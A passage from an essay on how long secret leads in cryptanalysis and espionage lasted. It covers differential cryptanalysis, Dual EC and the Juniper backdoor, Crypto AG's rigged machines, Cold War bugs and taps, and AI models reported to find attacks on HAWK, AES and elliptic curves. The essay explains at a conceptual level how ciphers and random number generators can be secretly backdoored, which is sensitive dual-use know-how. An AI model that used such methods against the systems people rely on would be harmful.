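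The tables do change the difference, but unevenly. One row of the first DES table turns 0000 into 1110 and 1011 into 1100. The inputs differ where 1011 has a 1, and the outputs differ only in the third position, written as 0010. If the attacker pairs each of the sixteen inputs with the one that differs from it by 1011, eight of the pairs produce this output difference. A perfectly even table would produce it once.

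The attacker chains together likely differences from one round to the next. If each of three links in the chain holds half the time, about one pair in eight will follow the whole chain. He then guesses the part of the key used in the last round and undoes that round for every pair he has collected. The predicted difference appears in about one pair in eight if the guess is right, and usually far less often if it is wrong. Once he has that part of the key, he can search for the rest.

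Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. It easily broke some other ciphers of the time, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Their 1992 attack on all sixteen rounds needed about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen blocks, and changing the tables usually made DES weaker. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that the team had known about the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers.

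The lead lasted 16 years and the secret 20 years. This is the best documented case of the NSA being far ahead of public researchers, although a private company shared the lead and may have made the discovery. The lead also covered only one technique. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, at Mitsubishi Electric, published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, and a year later used it to recover a DES key from about 2^43 blocks whose contents he knew. The DES tables have no special protection against linear cryptanalysis. The designers probably had not thought of it, unless the NSA knew and let the weakness stand.

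### Colliding fingerprints

A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string of bits, its fingerprint. Digital signatures usually cover the fingerprint instead of the file. An attacker who can make a collision, which is a pair of files with the same fingerprint, can therefore get a signature on one file and attach it to the other. With a 160-bit fingerprint, finding a collision by trial should take about 2^80 attempts.

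The NSA designed a 160-bit hash function called SHA, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 1993. In 1995 NIST replaced it with a corrected version, now called SHA-1, that added a one-bit shift to how the function processes a message. The NSA said the change fixed a flaw but would not say what the flaw was. In 1998 two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published a method that could find collisions in the original function in about 2^61 steps, half a million times fewer than brute force requires, but did not work on SHA-1.

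If the NSA had found the same flaw, it knew of it at least three years before the public did. But its lead was limited, because it had approved the faulty version only two years before the correction. In 2005 researchers in China published a theoretical attack on SHA-1 as well, and the NSA had not publicly warned of one.

Flame, a program that spied on computers in the Middle East until security researchers exposed it in May 2012, spread partly by posing as a Microsoft update. It used a forged certificate that relied on a collision, two different inputs with the same hash, in the older hash function MD5. A Microsoft licensing service had signed a harmless certificate, and the attackers moved the signature to one that let them sign software in Microsoft's name.

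Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, analysed Flame's forged certificate and found traces of an unpublished collision method. But he and two colleagues had published another method for the same type of collision in 2007, and the certificate dates from February 2010. Stevens and Max Fillinger reconstructed Flame's method more fully in 2015, and their results did not suggest that it needed less computation than the best public one. Flame's developers clearly had capable mathematicians. They may have had the method before 2007, but the certificate gives no evidence that they were ahead of public research.

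The forgery stayed secret for a little over two years. The collision helped get malicious software onto a victim's machine, so the cryptanalytic advantage also gave the attackers access. Someone trying to steal model weights could use secret mathematics in the same way, without having to decrypt a stolen file.

### What a large computing budget can add

A state may also be ahead because it can afford the computers for a calculation that everyone else knows how to do. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues examined this possibility in their paper on Logjam, an attack on the key exchange that Williamson and then Diffie and Hellman had invented. In the best method for solving discrete logarithms, most of the computation depends only on the prime. An attacker can do that part once and save the results, and then needs little more computation to break each exchange that uses the same prime. For a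 512-bit prime, the team spent a week on the preparation and could then break an exchange in about a minute.

Many servers used the same few 1,024-bit primes. The team estimated that preparing to break connections using one of these primes would take a single processor core about 45 million years, but that a state could do it within a year by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on special hardware. The state could then read connections to 18 percent of the million most popular websites that used encryption. Preparing for a second prime would let it read connections to 66 percent of the virtual private network servers the team surveyed, which provide encrypted links into company networks.

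Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, show that the agency decrypted such links on a large scale. The Logjam paper describes the documents as consistent with a calculation of this size, but they are also consistent with stolen keys or faulty equipment. Logjam estimates what a state could do, so it can't be counted as a known lead.

### Are the agencies decades ahead?

People often say that the NSA is 20 or 30 years ahead of public cryptography. The cases with usable dates do not support that.

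| Discovery | Known in secret | Found in public | Lead | How long the secret knowledge stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | nearly 28 years |
| Cocks's cipher | 1973 | 1977 | 3½ years | 24 years |
| Williamson's key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | 23 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | 20 years |
| Flaw in the original SHA | by 1995 | 1998 | at least 3 years, if it was the same flaw | the NSA has never described it |
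| MD5 collisions of the type in Flame | by 2010 | 2007 | none shown | just over 2 years |

Only the last column has values over 20 years. The "decades ahead" claim may come partly from confusing the two lengths. Someone who learned in 1997 what GCHQ had done in 1970 could easily conclude that it had been 27 years ahead.

The leads look shorter in the later cases, and they may well be, because few university researchers worked on ciphers in 1974, whereas many do now and try to break proposed standards in open competitions. But the table can include only leads that have ended or been exposed. A 16-year lead that began in 2012 would still be running, and nobody outside the agency would know to add it. Six cases of such different kinds are also too few to establish a trend. A lead of several years in some specialised area is plausible today, and a longer one is possible, but the known cases don't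 support a general lead of decades.

### What Mythos Preview found

AI models have made it much cheaper to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's model Mythos Preview found. Finding each one cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using the model.

The first was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. Mythos Preview found one, though one of the two copies working on the idea wrongly rejected it before the other made it work. Finding, developing and checking the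 attack took about 60 hours.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and no one was using HAWK to protect real systems. But the designers would have to double the size of its keys to restore the intended security, which would remove much of its appeal.

The second attack was on AES, the successor to DES and the most widely used cipher of its type. This version of AES has ten rounds, and researchers study shortened versions to gauge its safety margin. Mythos Preview found an attack on seven rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still far from practical because it requires the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages.

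At first the model made no serious attempt, because it treated AES as too well studied to yield a new attack. An Anthropic researcher sent a few short messages encouraging it to keep trying, and it produced the central idea three days after the last one. Two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that the attack was correct. Neither project relied on a specialist. The person guiding the work on HAWK was not an expert in lattices, and the researchers who checked the AES result had to learn much of the cryptography first.

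In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) notes that the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. A large staff gives an agency less of an edge if someone with a capable model and $100,000 can get publishable results in a week. The NSA can use such models too, and it can afford to run them for much longer.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

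In its July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found an attack that mattered to systems in use. The question was no longer hypothetical by 2 December, when the NSA advised operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. One reason it gave was that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement with two other US offices the same day, the NSA said these advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

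Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the mathematics itself and had "always existed". They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. NIST (2026) had already expressed confidence in those standards, although Soghoian points out that its assurance seems to concern separate research that Anthropic had published in November.

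Outsiders tried to work out which algorithms were involved. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA told operators to remove several methods, including some common on websites. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) inferred from the details that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Elliptic-curve cryptography can perform Williamson's exchange with points on a curve instead of remainders. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified the stronger alternatives, so their appearance in the new advice proved little.

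Later reports support Valsorda's reading. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the finding in November. Schneier's claim and the Times report both depend on unnamed sources. Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was also at risk.

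A curve described as "broken" may still be impractical to attack. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, and cryptographers would call the curve broken if somebody found a much faster method, even if it still needed too much computing power to use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is right, a state with a large budget would be among the first able to use the discovery.

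### The request to pause

The NSA asked AI labs to stop their AI work on cryptography. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story citing two unnamed sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused this work. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research and give the agency the first look at significant findings.

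Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. The low cost of the July attacks supports Soghoian's view. One of the Reuters sources also mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Keeping the details secret could still give organisations time to replace vulnerable systems, even if it cannot stop others from finding the same flaw.

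Two labs found such weaknesses within a few months of each other, which suggests that others with comparable models could too. The evidence would be stronger if the discoveries were entirely unconnected, but the labs use similar methods and read the same literature. The companies say only that they worked separately. OpenAI may also have heard that there was something to find, which would have made its search easier.

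### Whether a state already knew

None of this shows whether an intelligence agency had found the weaknesses first. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its list of algorithms approved for classified information and kept a larger curve, and cryptographers have speculated about the reason ever since. The NSA's correction to SHA is a precedent, since it was unexplained but turned out to have a sound mathematical reason. But an agency might prefer a larger curve simply for a larger security margin, and the NSA said at the time that it was preparing for quantum computers.

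If Wang is right, the NSA's lead was at least 11 years, longer than any in the table except the one on differential cryptanalysis. Secrecy would then be part of the reason leads appear to have shortened since the 1970s.

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the discovery was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This is some evidence against Wang's theory. However, the centre is part of GCHQ and learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse may not have known what the NSA had known before, and could hardly have told reporters if he had.

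The request to pause doesn't show whether intelligence agencies already knew about the weakness. An agency would want the labs to stop if it had been using the weakness and their work might make it useless, or if it had just learned of the weakness and feared an adversary would steal the work. No public evidence shows whether China or Russia knew. An AI lab that relied on the affected algorithms therefore cannot tell whether its encrypted traffic was safe before October 2026.

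## Encryption equipment weakened before it was sold

An intelligence agency that can get a manufacturer to build a weakness into a cipher doesn't have to wait for its mathematicians to find one. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. They weakened the machines and read the customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018. Proof became public only in February 2020, although some customers had found weaknesses decades earlier and newspapers had printed largely accurate accusations in the 1990s.

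*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws mainly on two leaked internal histories, one from each agency, in which the agencies described their own success. *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) called for the release of the decrypted messages, which were still secret, so outsiders could not check the success rates in the histories.

### The agreement with Hagelin

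Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made his fortune in the Second World War from a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in huge numbers. After the war most countries relied on Hagelin machines, and American codebreakers could read the messages sent with them. By the early 1950s he was developing a new model, the CX-52, whose wheels moved irregularly, which defeated the codebreakers' existing methods.

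William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker, offered his old friend Hagelin a deal, and they shook hands on it over dinner in Washington in 1951 without putting it in writing. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and sell weaker ones to everyone else. *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020) reports that the deal also included his promise to give the Americans first refusal if he ever sold the company.

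Miller writes that Hagelin kept to the agreement from the outset. But Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, an account by two Dutch experts on cipher machines who advised the reporters, reports that in 1957, with unsold stock piling up, he secretly sold 347 of the new machines to countries on the forbidden list. The CIA replaced the handshake agreement with a written licence in 1960 and paid him for the sales he gave up. A few years later, the CIA and NSA agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would learn different ideas of how to use the machines securely.

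### Making a weak cipher look strong

Until electronics replaced gears in the 1960s, the customers were buying inferior machines, but nobody had tampered with the ciphers. Hagelin's engineers had little experience with circuits, so the NSA designed the cipher for the electronic machines. Such a machine uses the key to generate a long stream of bits and adds the stream to the message. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a circuit could produce a stream that looked random but repeated itself soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern.

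The basic component was a shift register, a row of positions that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step the bits move one place to the left and the leftmost bit comes out. The circuit fills the gap on the right with the sum of the bits that had been in certain positions, counting 1 plus 1 as 0. Suppose a four-position register starts at 1000. If the circuit adds the first and second bits, the output runs for 15 bits before it repeats. If one connection is changed so that the circuit adds the first and third bits instead, the output repeats after only six.

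Real machines used longer registers in more complicated arrangements, which gave the designer many more places to hide a bad choice. A buyer who tested a sample of the output would have seen a plausible mixture of 0s and 1s. But once the stream repeats, two stretches of text share the same added bits, which gives the codebreaker a depth, as the Germans had with Naval Cypher No. 3.

The first electronic model, the H-460, went on sale in 1967 according to Miller and in 1970 according to Crypto Museum. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and weakened ones for the rest. Over time the NSA took Spain, Greece, Italy, Turkey and other NATO members off the friendly list, which shocked the Germans.

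### Running the company

By the late 1960s Hagelin was nearing 80, and the CIA worried about who would own Crypto AG next. The CIA and the BND jointly bought the company in June 1970, for $5.75 million according to Miller and about $7 million according to Crypto Museum. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved.

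Nearly all the employees were also unaware that the ciphers had been weakened, and good engineers caused constant trouble by repairing them. When Syria found a weakness in a voice encryptor, Peter Frutiger, the head of research, replaced the cipher with a secure one, and the NSA could no longer read Syrian traffic. The chief executive fired him in 1977, although the NSA and CIA had wanted to keep him because a resentful former employee might talk. In 2020 Frutiger said he had known about the operation all along and had left for reasons of conscience. Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who joined the company in 1978, designed an unbreakable cipher that got so far into production that the company had to sell 50 of the machines, but the agencies did not mind because the buyers were banks.

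Crypto Museum reports that by about 1980 the NSA could read 96 percent of the messages it intercepted from electronic machines that the agencies had influenced. It could read about 7 percent of those from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that refused to cooperate.

### Customers who found the flaws

Italy and Egypt had discovered the weakness of the H-460 by 1976. In 1978 Yugoslav officials showed two visiting employees how to break another model. In February 1979 Jürg Spörndli, an engineer at the company, worked out that an attacker who knew 100 characters of a message could break its best-selling machines. That June the Argentine navy found the same flaw and summoned the chief executive to Buenos Aires.

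He offered the Argentines a replacement cipher that the NSA had designed. It stopped the attack they had found, but the NSA could still read their messages with more computing power. According to Crypto Museum, the Argentines really wanted to exploit the flaw against their neighbours, and wanted the company not to warn those neighbours.

The agencies also recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor who advised the company from about 1980 to 1995 and knew who owned it. Widman readily admitted to customers that the existing ciphers were weak, said they predated him, and promised to fix them. His 1981 replacement cipher could withstand advanced attacks by people who knew part of a message, but the agencies could still break it as easily as before.

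After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina concluded that Britain and the United States had been reading its messages. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed the breach on an old analogue device that scrambled phone calls. He insisted that the digital machines were secure, and Argentina kept buying them.

### Public warnings

In April 1986 a bomb in a West Berlin disco killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman. US President Ronald Reagan announced air strikes on Libya, called the evidence against it "irrefutable", and described what Libya's embassy in East Berlin had reported to Tripoli the day after the attack. Anyone listening could tell that the Americans were reading Libyan messages, and Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines.

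Iranian officials questioned Hans Bühler, the company's salesman, but kept using its equipment. The warning had made almost no difference two years later, in 1988, when the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, between 80 and 90 percent of Iran's traffic.

Iran arrested Bühler in March 1992. Miller presents this as Iran finally acting on its suspicions. Crypto Museum doubts it, because the Iranians never mentioned rigged equipment, and the CIA came to believe they wanted to trade Bühler for an Iranian whom Switzerland had arrested. Either way, the arrest did more damage than Reagan's speech. The BND secretly supplied $1 million for bail, and Bühler, who had known nothing about the operation, came home in January 1993. Crypto AG fired him two months later. He talked to the press, contacted Frutiger, and in 1994 said on television that the BND was behind the company.

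Swiss police examined the machines and found no evidence of tampering. That finding was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the Swiss government had known about the operation since at least 1993 and had used intelligence from it, as a parliamentary inquiry established in 2020.

The affair frightened the Germans, who were also unhappy about spying on European allies. They expected to have to put money into the company, which was no longer profitable. The CIA bought their half for $17.1 million, and they had left the partnership by June 1994.

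In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published the minutes of a 1975 meeting at which an NSA mathematician had discussed the design of Crypto AG's machines. The company's chief executive blamed disgruntled employees and called the rest "pure invention". Specialists believed the newspaper, and in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, Schneier (2020) wrote that the final disclosure "isn't really news", although the documents were new.

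### Why customers kept buying

A government that distrusted its machines had few good alternatives. Egypt eventually switched to Mils Electronic, an Austrian company that was also under Western control, though it is unclear how much this affected its products. When Chile threatened to buy from the American company Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would not get an export licence, knowing that the NSA could block one. Gretag's machines were secure, so the agencies cut Crypto's prices and spread rumours about Gretag. Iraq avoided the problem by insisting on domestic equipment, but many governments lacked the mathematicians to design their own.

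The company could also answer complaints too easily. A flaw found by a customer showed only that one cipher was weak, which could happen to an honest manufacturer. The company then supplied an improved cipher, which probably made it look responsive. Showing that the flaw was deliberate would have required evidence about the company's owners, which was kept secret in Liechtenstein and in the agencies' files.

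The Soviet Union and China, America's main adversaries, never bought from the company because they suspected it had ties to the West. They could act on suspicion alone because they could make their own machines.

Argentina's time to discovery, counted from the purchase, was about nine years for finding a flaw and 50 years for learning who had put it there. The operation's working life is also uncertain. Former officials told Miller that the CIA ran it until selling off the assets in 2018, which would make it about half a century, but the CIA's history dates from 2004 and doesn't say when the operation ended. The operation was yielding less by the time it ended, which Miller attributes to the spread of cheap encryption online. The company had stopped making a profit in 1987, five years before Bühler's arrest, so changes in the market seem to have hurt the operation more than press coverage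 did.

### A random number generator with a hidden key

By the 2000s most encryption ran as software that followed public standards, so a weakness in a standard could reach far more users than one in a Swiss machine. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the NSA got a suspicious random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into standards at NIST and two other bodies.

Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys. They collect a little real randomness, for example from unpredictable hardware events, and a random number generator stretches it into a long series of numbers with a fixed procedure. The generator keeps a secret internal state that changes at every step. Some of its numbers become keys, while others are sent unencrypted as labels at the start of a new connection. Nobody should be able to work out the keys from the labels, but anyone who learns the internal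 state can calculate every later number.

A small version of Dual EC can use the same arithmetic as Williamson's key exchange, with remainders taken after dividing by 23 and with 5 and 10 as the public constants. If the internal state is 15, the generator outputs 19, the remainder of 5^15. Its next state is 5, the remainder of 10^15, and its next output is 20, the remainder of 5^5.

An eavesdropper who sees the 19 should not be able to predict the 20. But the constant 10 is the remainder of 5^3, and anyone who knows this can cube 19, take the remainder, and get 5, the generator's new state, which produces the 20. This works because (5^15)^3 equals (5^3)^15.

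With such small numbers, anyone could find the 3 by trial. Dual EC's constants were two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve such as P-256, and no published method can recover the number relating them. But a designer could pick the number first, use it to calculate one point from the other, and keep it. The real generator dropped 16 bits from each output, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. If P-256 is as weak as reports in December 2026 suggested, people who never had the number may eventually be able to calculate it from P and Q.

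In October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q came from. A colleague on the standards committee replied that it was in essence the public half of a key pair. He added that Q could have been chosen in a way that would have reassured people, but the NSA had vetoed this and he was "not allowed to publicly discuss it". NIST published the standard in June 2006 anyway. Users could in principle generate their own points, but NIST advised against it and refused to certify products that did.

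Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, made the problem public at a conference in August 2007 with *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They noted that the standard did not state how Q had been derived and that a number relating it to P must exist, but they did not say that anyone had the number. That November, Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness could "only be described as a backdoor". NIST told him in writing that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and left the standard in place.

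Cryptographers wrongly assumed that nobody would use Dual EC after this, since it was also extremely slow. Dozens of commercial software packages included it, and RSA Security had made it the default in a widely used product. In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using Dual EC that month and removed it from its guidance in 2014. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default.

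Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept the number. Richard George, a former technical director there, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had been happy for others to choose different points. Bernstein and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain the refusal to certify other points, the ban on discussing a safer Q, or the payment to RSA Security. Their case is much stronger. They and others also showed that the attack was practical by replacing the constants in several products with their own, whose relation they knew. They broke one product's connections in under three seconds on a small cluster of computers. The public had a specific and correct warning about a year after the standard came out, but evidence strong enough to make NIST act took six more years to emerge.

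### Juniper's stolen lock

Anyone who can change one of the constants can take over the weakness. Somebody did this to Juniper Networks, an American company whose NetScreen devices create encrypted links into company networks. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what happened by reverse-engineering dozens of versions of ScreenOS, the devices' software.

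Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS in 2008, with its own Q instead of the NSA's. It fed the output into a second generator so that outsiders would never see Dual EC's numbers directly. But the two generators shared a counter, and Dual EC always left it at the value at which the second stopped, so the second generator never ran. In the same release, Juniper lengthened the random labels that its devices sent openly from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes, so the old labels would have been too short. The researchers could not establish why Juniper made these changes, and the company declined to explain.

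By September 2012 an intruder had got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the software's self-test, so the test still passed. From then on, anyone who knew the number behind the new Q could decrypt recorded traffic, and the number behind the old Q no longer worked.

In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS used the company's own Dual EC points and should not be vulnerable. By then the intruder had already replaced Juniper's point Q with another. Juniper found the change in an internal code review in December 2015, more than three years after it was made, and at first only restored its old Q. It removed Dual EC only after the researchers' findings had reached the press.

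### What a buyer can inspect

Testing the output would not have exposed the change at Juniper, because Checkoway and colleagues found that no one without the secret could distinguish the altered software's numbers from those of earlier versions. A laboratory had certified ScreenOS without noticing that the second generator never ran. Crypto AG's customers had a similar problem when they tested samples from their machines. The people who found flaws most readily, such as Spörndli and Caflisch, had access to the design.

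People who have the full design can still miss a weakness if they trust the designer. Kelsey had the full specification of Dual EC and asked the right question, but relied on the NSA for the advanced mathematics. Cryptography Engineering's *On the Juniper backdoor* describes the threat as the possibility that "the developers are not your friend". Juniper's developers may have been honest, but their customers were still exposed to an intruder in the company's source code. In the SolarWinds case, spies similarly hid malicious code in a software company's updates.

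An AI lab has the same problem with its network equipment, its encryption software and the cloud providers that often run its models. A company that sent valuable files through a NetScreen device in 2013 would have found no sign of eavesdropping in its own logs, because an eavesdropper could copy the encrypted traffic anywhere along its route. Encrypting the files first with another supplier's software would have helped, but both suppliers might have been using Dual EC.

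## Bugs, cable taps and spies

An eavesdropper who has weakened a cipher machine still has to intercept and break the messages. With a microphone in the room or a spy on the staff, he can get the secrets before anyone encrypts them. Some Cold War advantages of this kind lasted well over a decade, even though the victims often noticed early that something was wrong.

### The Great Seal

On 4 August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave Averell Harriman, the US ambassador in Moscow, a carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952. The carving contained a small metal chamber closed by a thin diaphragm, with no power supply. The NSA's *Cold War* exhibit (2021) explains that Soviet agents aimed radio waves at it from a van parked outside. Speech in the room made the diaphragm vibrate, which altered the radio signal, and the agents could turn these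 changes back into speech. When they switched off their transmitter, the carving gave off no signal that a search team could detect.

American technicians had checked the residence for unexplained radio transmissions and found none. George Kennan, who became ambassador in 1952, was not reassured. In his memoirs, quoted in Amusing Planet's *The Great Seal Bug* (2021), he wrote that either the Soviets had changed their habits, though he saw no other sign of this, or "our methods of detection were out of date". That September two State Department technicians searched again, one of them staying in the residence disguised as a house guest. Kennan dictated an old dispatch aloud to prompt the eavesdroppers to switch on the bug, and the technicians traced the signal to the carving.

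The device went undiscovered for about seven years. The Americans then kept it secret for another eight, until Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge showed it at the United Nations in 1960 to answer Soviet complaints about American spy flights. The CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* opens with this scene.

### The embassy typewriters

In August 1983 an ally told the Americans that it had found a Soviet bug in equipment at one of its own embassies. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, the agency's analysts examined the device and reasoned that nobody would spend so much developing a bug to use it only once. They proposed to replace all the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and inspect the old machines in the United States.

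President Reagan approved the plan, called Project Gunman, in February 1984. The NSA told almost nobody, because it didn't want the Soviets to interfere. The ambassador learned about it from a handwritten note and told his staff they were getting an upgrade. The Soviets shut down the embassy's elevator after the first day of deliveries, so the team had to carry most of the equipment by hand, about ten tons in and eleven tons out.

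About 25 people X-rayed the machines and took them apart in trailers at NSA headquarters. Many expected to find a bug in the cipher equipment. On the evening of 23 July, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits hidden inside a metal bar. The searchers eventually found 16 bugged typewriters, 13 from the Moscow embassy and three from the consulate in Leningrad.

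A Selectric prints with a metal ball that turns and tilts to bring the right character over the paper. Small metal arms control the ball, and each character needs its own combination of arm movements. The Soviets had replaced six arms with ones with magnets in their tips, and sensors in the bar detected which ones moved. The circuits reduced each character to four bits, stored eight characters, and sent them by radio in a very short burst. Four bits allow only 16 values, fewer than the characters on the ball, so the Soviets probably had to reconstruct the text from how likely each letter was.

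Inspectors had missed all this for several reasons. The bursts ended before the inspectors' equipment, some of it designed in the 1950s, could register them. The Soviets transmitted on frequencies close to those of their television stations and could turn the bugs off when a search team arrived. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney, but nobody worked out what it was for. A technician who examined typewriters that year X-rayed only the motor and the parts that started it, because he assumed a bug would draw on the machine's power supply. But the earliest bugs ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. Later bugs used mains power, which required the extra coil that led to their discovery in 1984.

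The first bugged typewriter had gone to Moscow in October 1976, so the bugs went undiscovered for nearly eight years. The Soviets were still bugging more typewriters in January 1984, six months before the X-ray. CBS broke the story in March 1985. By then it was too late to establish what the Soviets had read, because the State Department destroyed its records every two years and the FBI could not find out which offices had used the machines.

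### The Berlin Tunnel

The CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, dug a 1,476-foot tunnel from a warehouse in West Berlin to three Soviet and East German telephone cables under a road in the East. They connected the first tap on 11 May 1955. Over the next eleven months they recorded so much that transcribers were still working on the backlog in September 1958. The CIA's internal history, *The Berlin Tunnel Operation* (1968), records that they transcribed 368,000 Soviet conversations in full.

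George Blake, an MI6 officer who spied for the Soviet Union, had told his Soviet contact about the tunnel in late 1953, when the planners chose the site. The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, knew of the taps about a year and a half before they existed. But stopping the operation might have led investigators to Blake, because few people in the West knew about the plan. The Irish Times' *In Cold War game, the CIA coup was not all it seemed* cites a book co-written by Sergei Kondrashev, Blake's KGB handler, who said Soviet officials let the operation go ahead for this reason.

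In April 1956 heavy rain flooded the cables and gave the Soviets an excuse to dig. Shortly before one in the morning on 22 April, 40 or 50 men began digging above the tap. The CIA had put a microphone in the tap chamber and heard the men mistake the chamber for a manhole. For hours they thought the trap door to the tunnel was a box and worried that it might be booby-trapped. When they understood what they had found, one of the Germans called it "a filthy trick".

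CIA staff studied these recordings and what Soviet signals officers had said on the tapped lines. In August they concluded that the discovery was "purely fortuitous" and that nobody had betrayed the tunnel. They had good evidence that the diggers and the signals officers were surprised, but those men did not know what the KGB knew. The CIA did not learn that Blake had betrayed the tunnel until after his exposure in 1961.

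The CIA's *Berlin Tunnel* (2024) says the discovery was planned, while its document collection *On the Front Lines of the Cold War* accepts the 1956 description of the digging as accurate. Both can be right if a few officials used the rain as a pretext and sent out a crew that knew nothing about the tunnel. The CIA has found no sign that the Soviets put false information on the lines, so the tunnel gave the West genuine intelligence throughout its operation. The Soviet officers whose calls the CIA was recording did not know about the taps, but the KGB did, and it in effect gave up the army's secrets to protect Blake.

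### Ivy Bells

In the early 1970s, US Navy divers working from a submarine placed a recording device around a Soviet military cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk. It picked up the signals without cutting into the cable, and divers returned periodically to collect the tapes. The operation, called Ivy Bells, lasted almost a decade. In 1981 satellites showed Soviet warships and a salvage vessel anchored above the cable. *The Mission Behind Operation Ivy Bells and How It Was Discovered* recounts that the submarine USS Parche went to retrieve the device and found it gone.

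The Americans knew they had lost the tap but not why. In January 1980 Ronald Pelton, a bankrupt former NSA analyst, had gone to the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell what he remembered. He brought no documents, and the KGB paid him about $35,000 over several years. The FBI had recorded his calls to the embassy but could not identify the caller until October 1985, after Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who had defected to the United States, gave information about him.

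The *New York Times* published an article about American undersea eavesdropping in 1975, but the tap continued. Pelton apparently gave the Soviets enough detail to find it, although when the FBI later asked him to mark its location on a map, he was far off. NBC and the *Washington Post* reported the story around the time of his trial in May 1986, about 15 years after the operation began.

### John Walker

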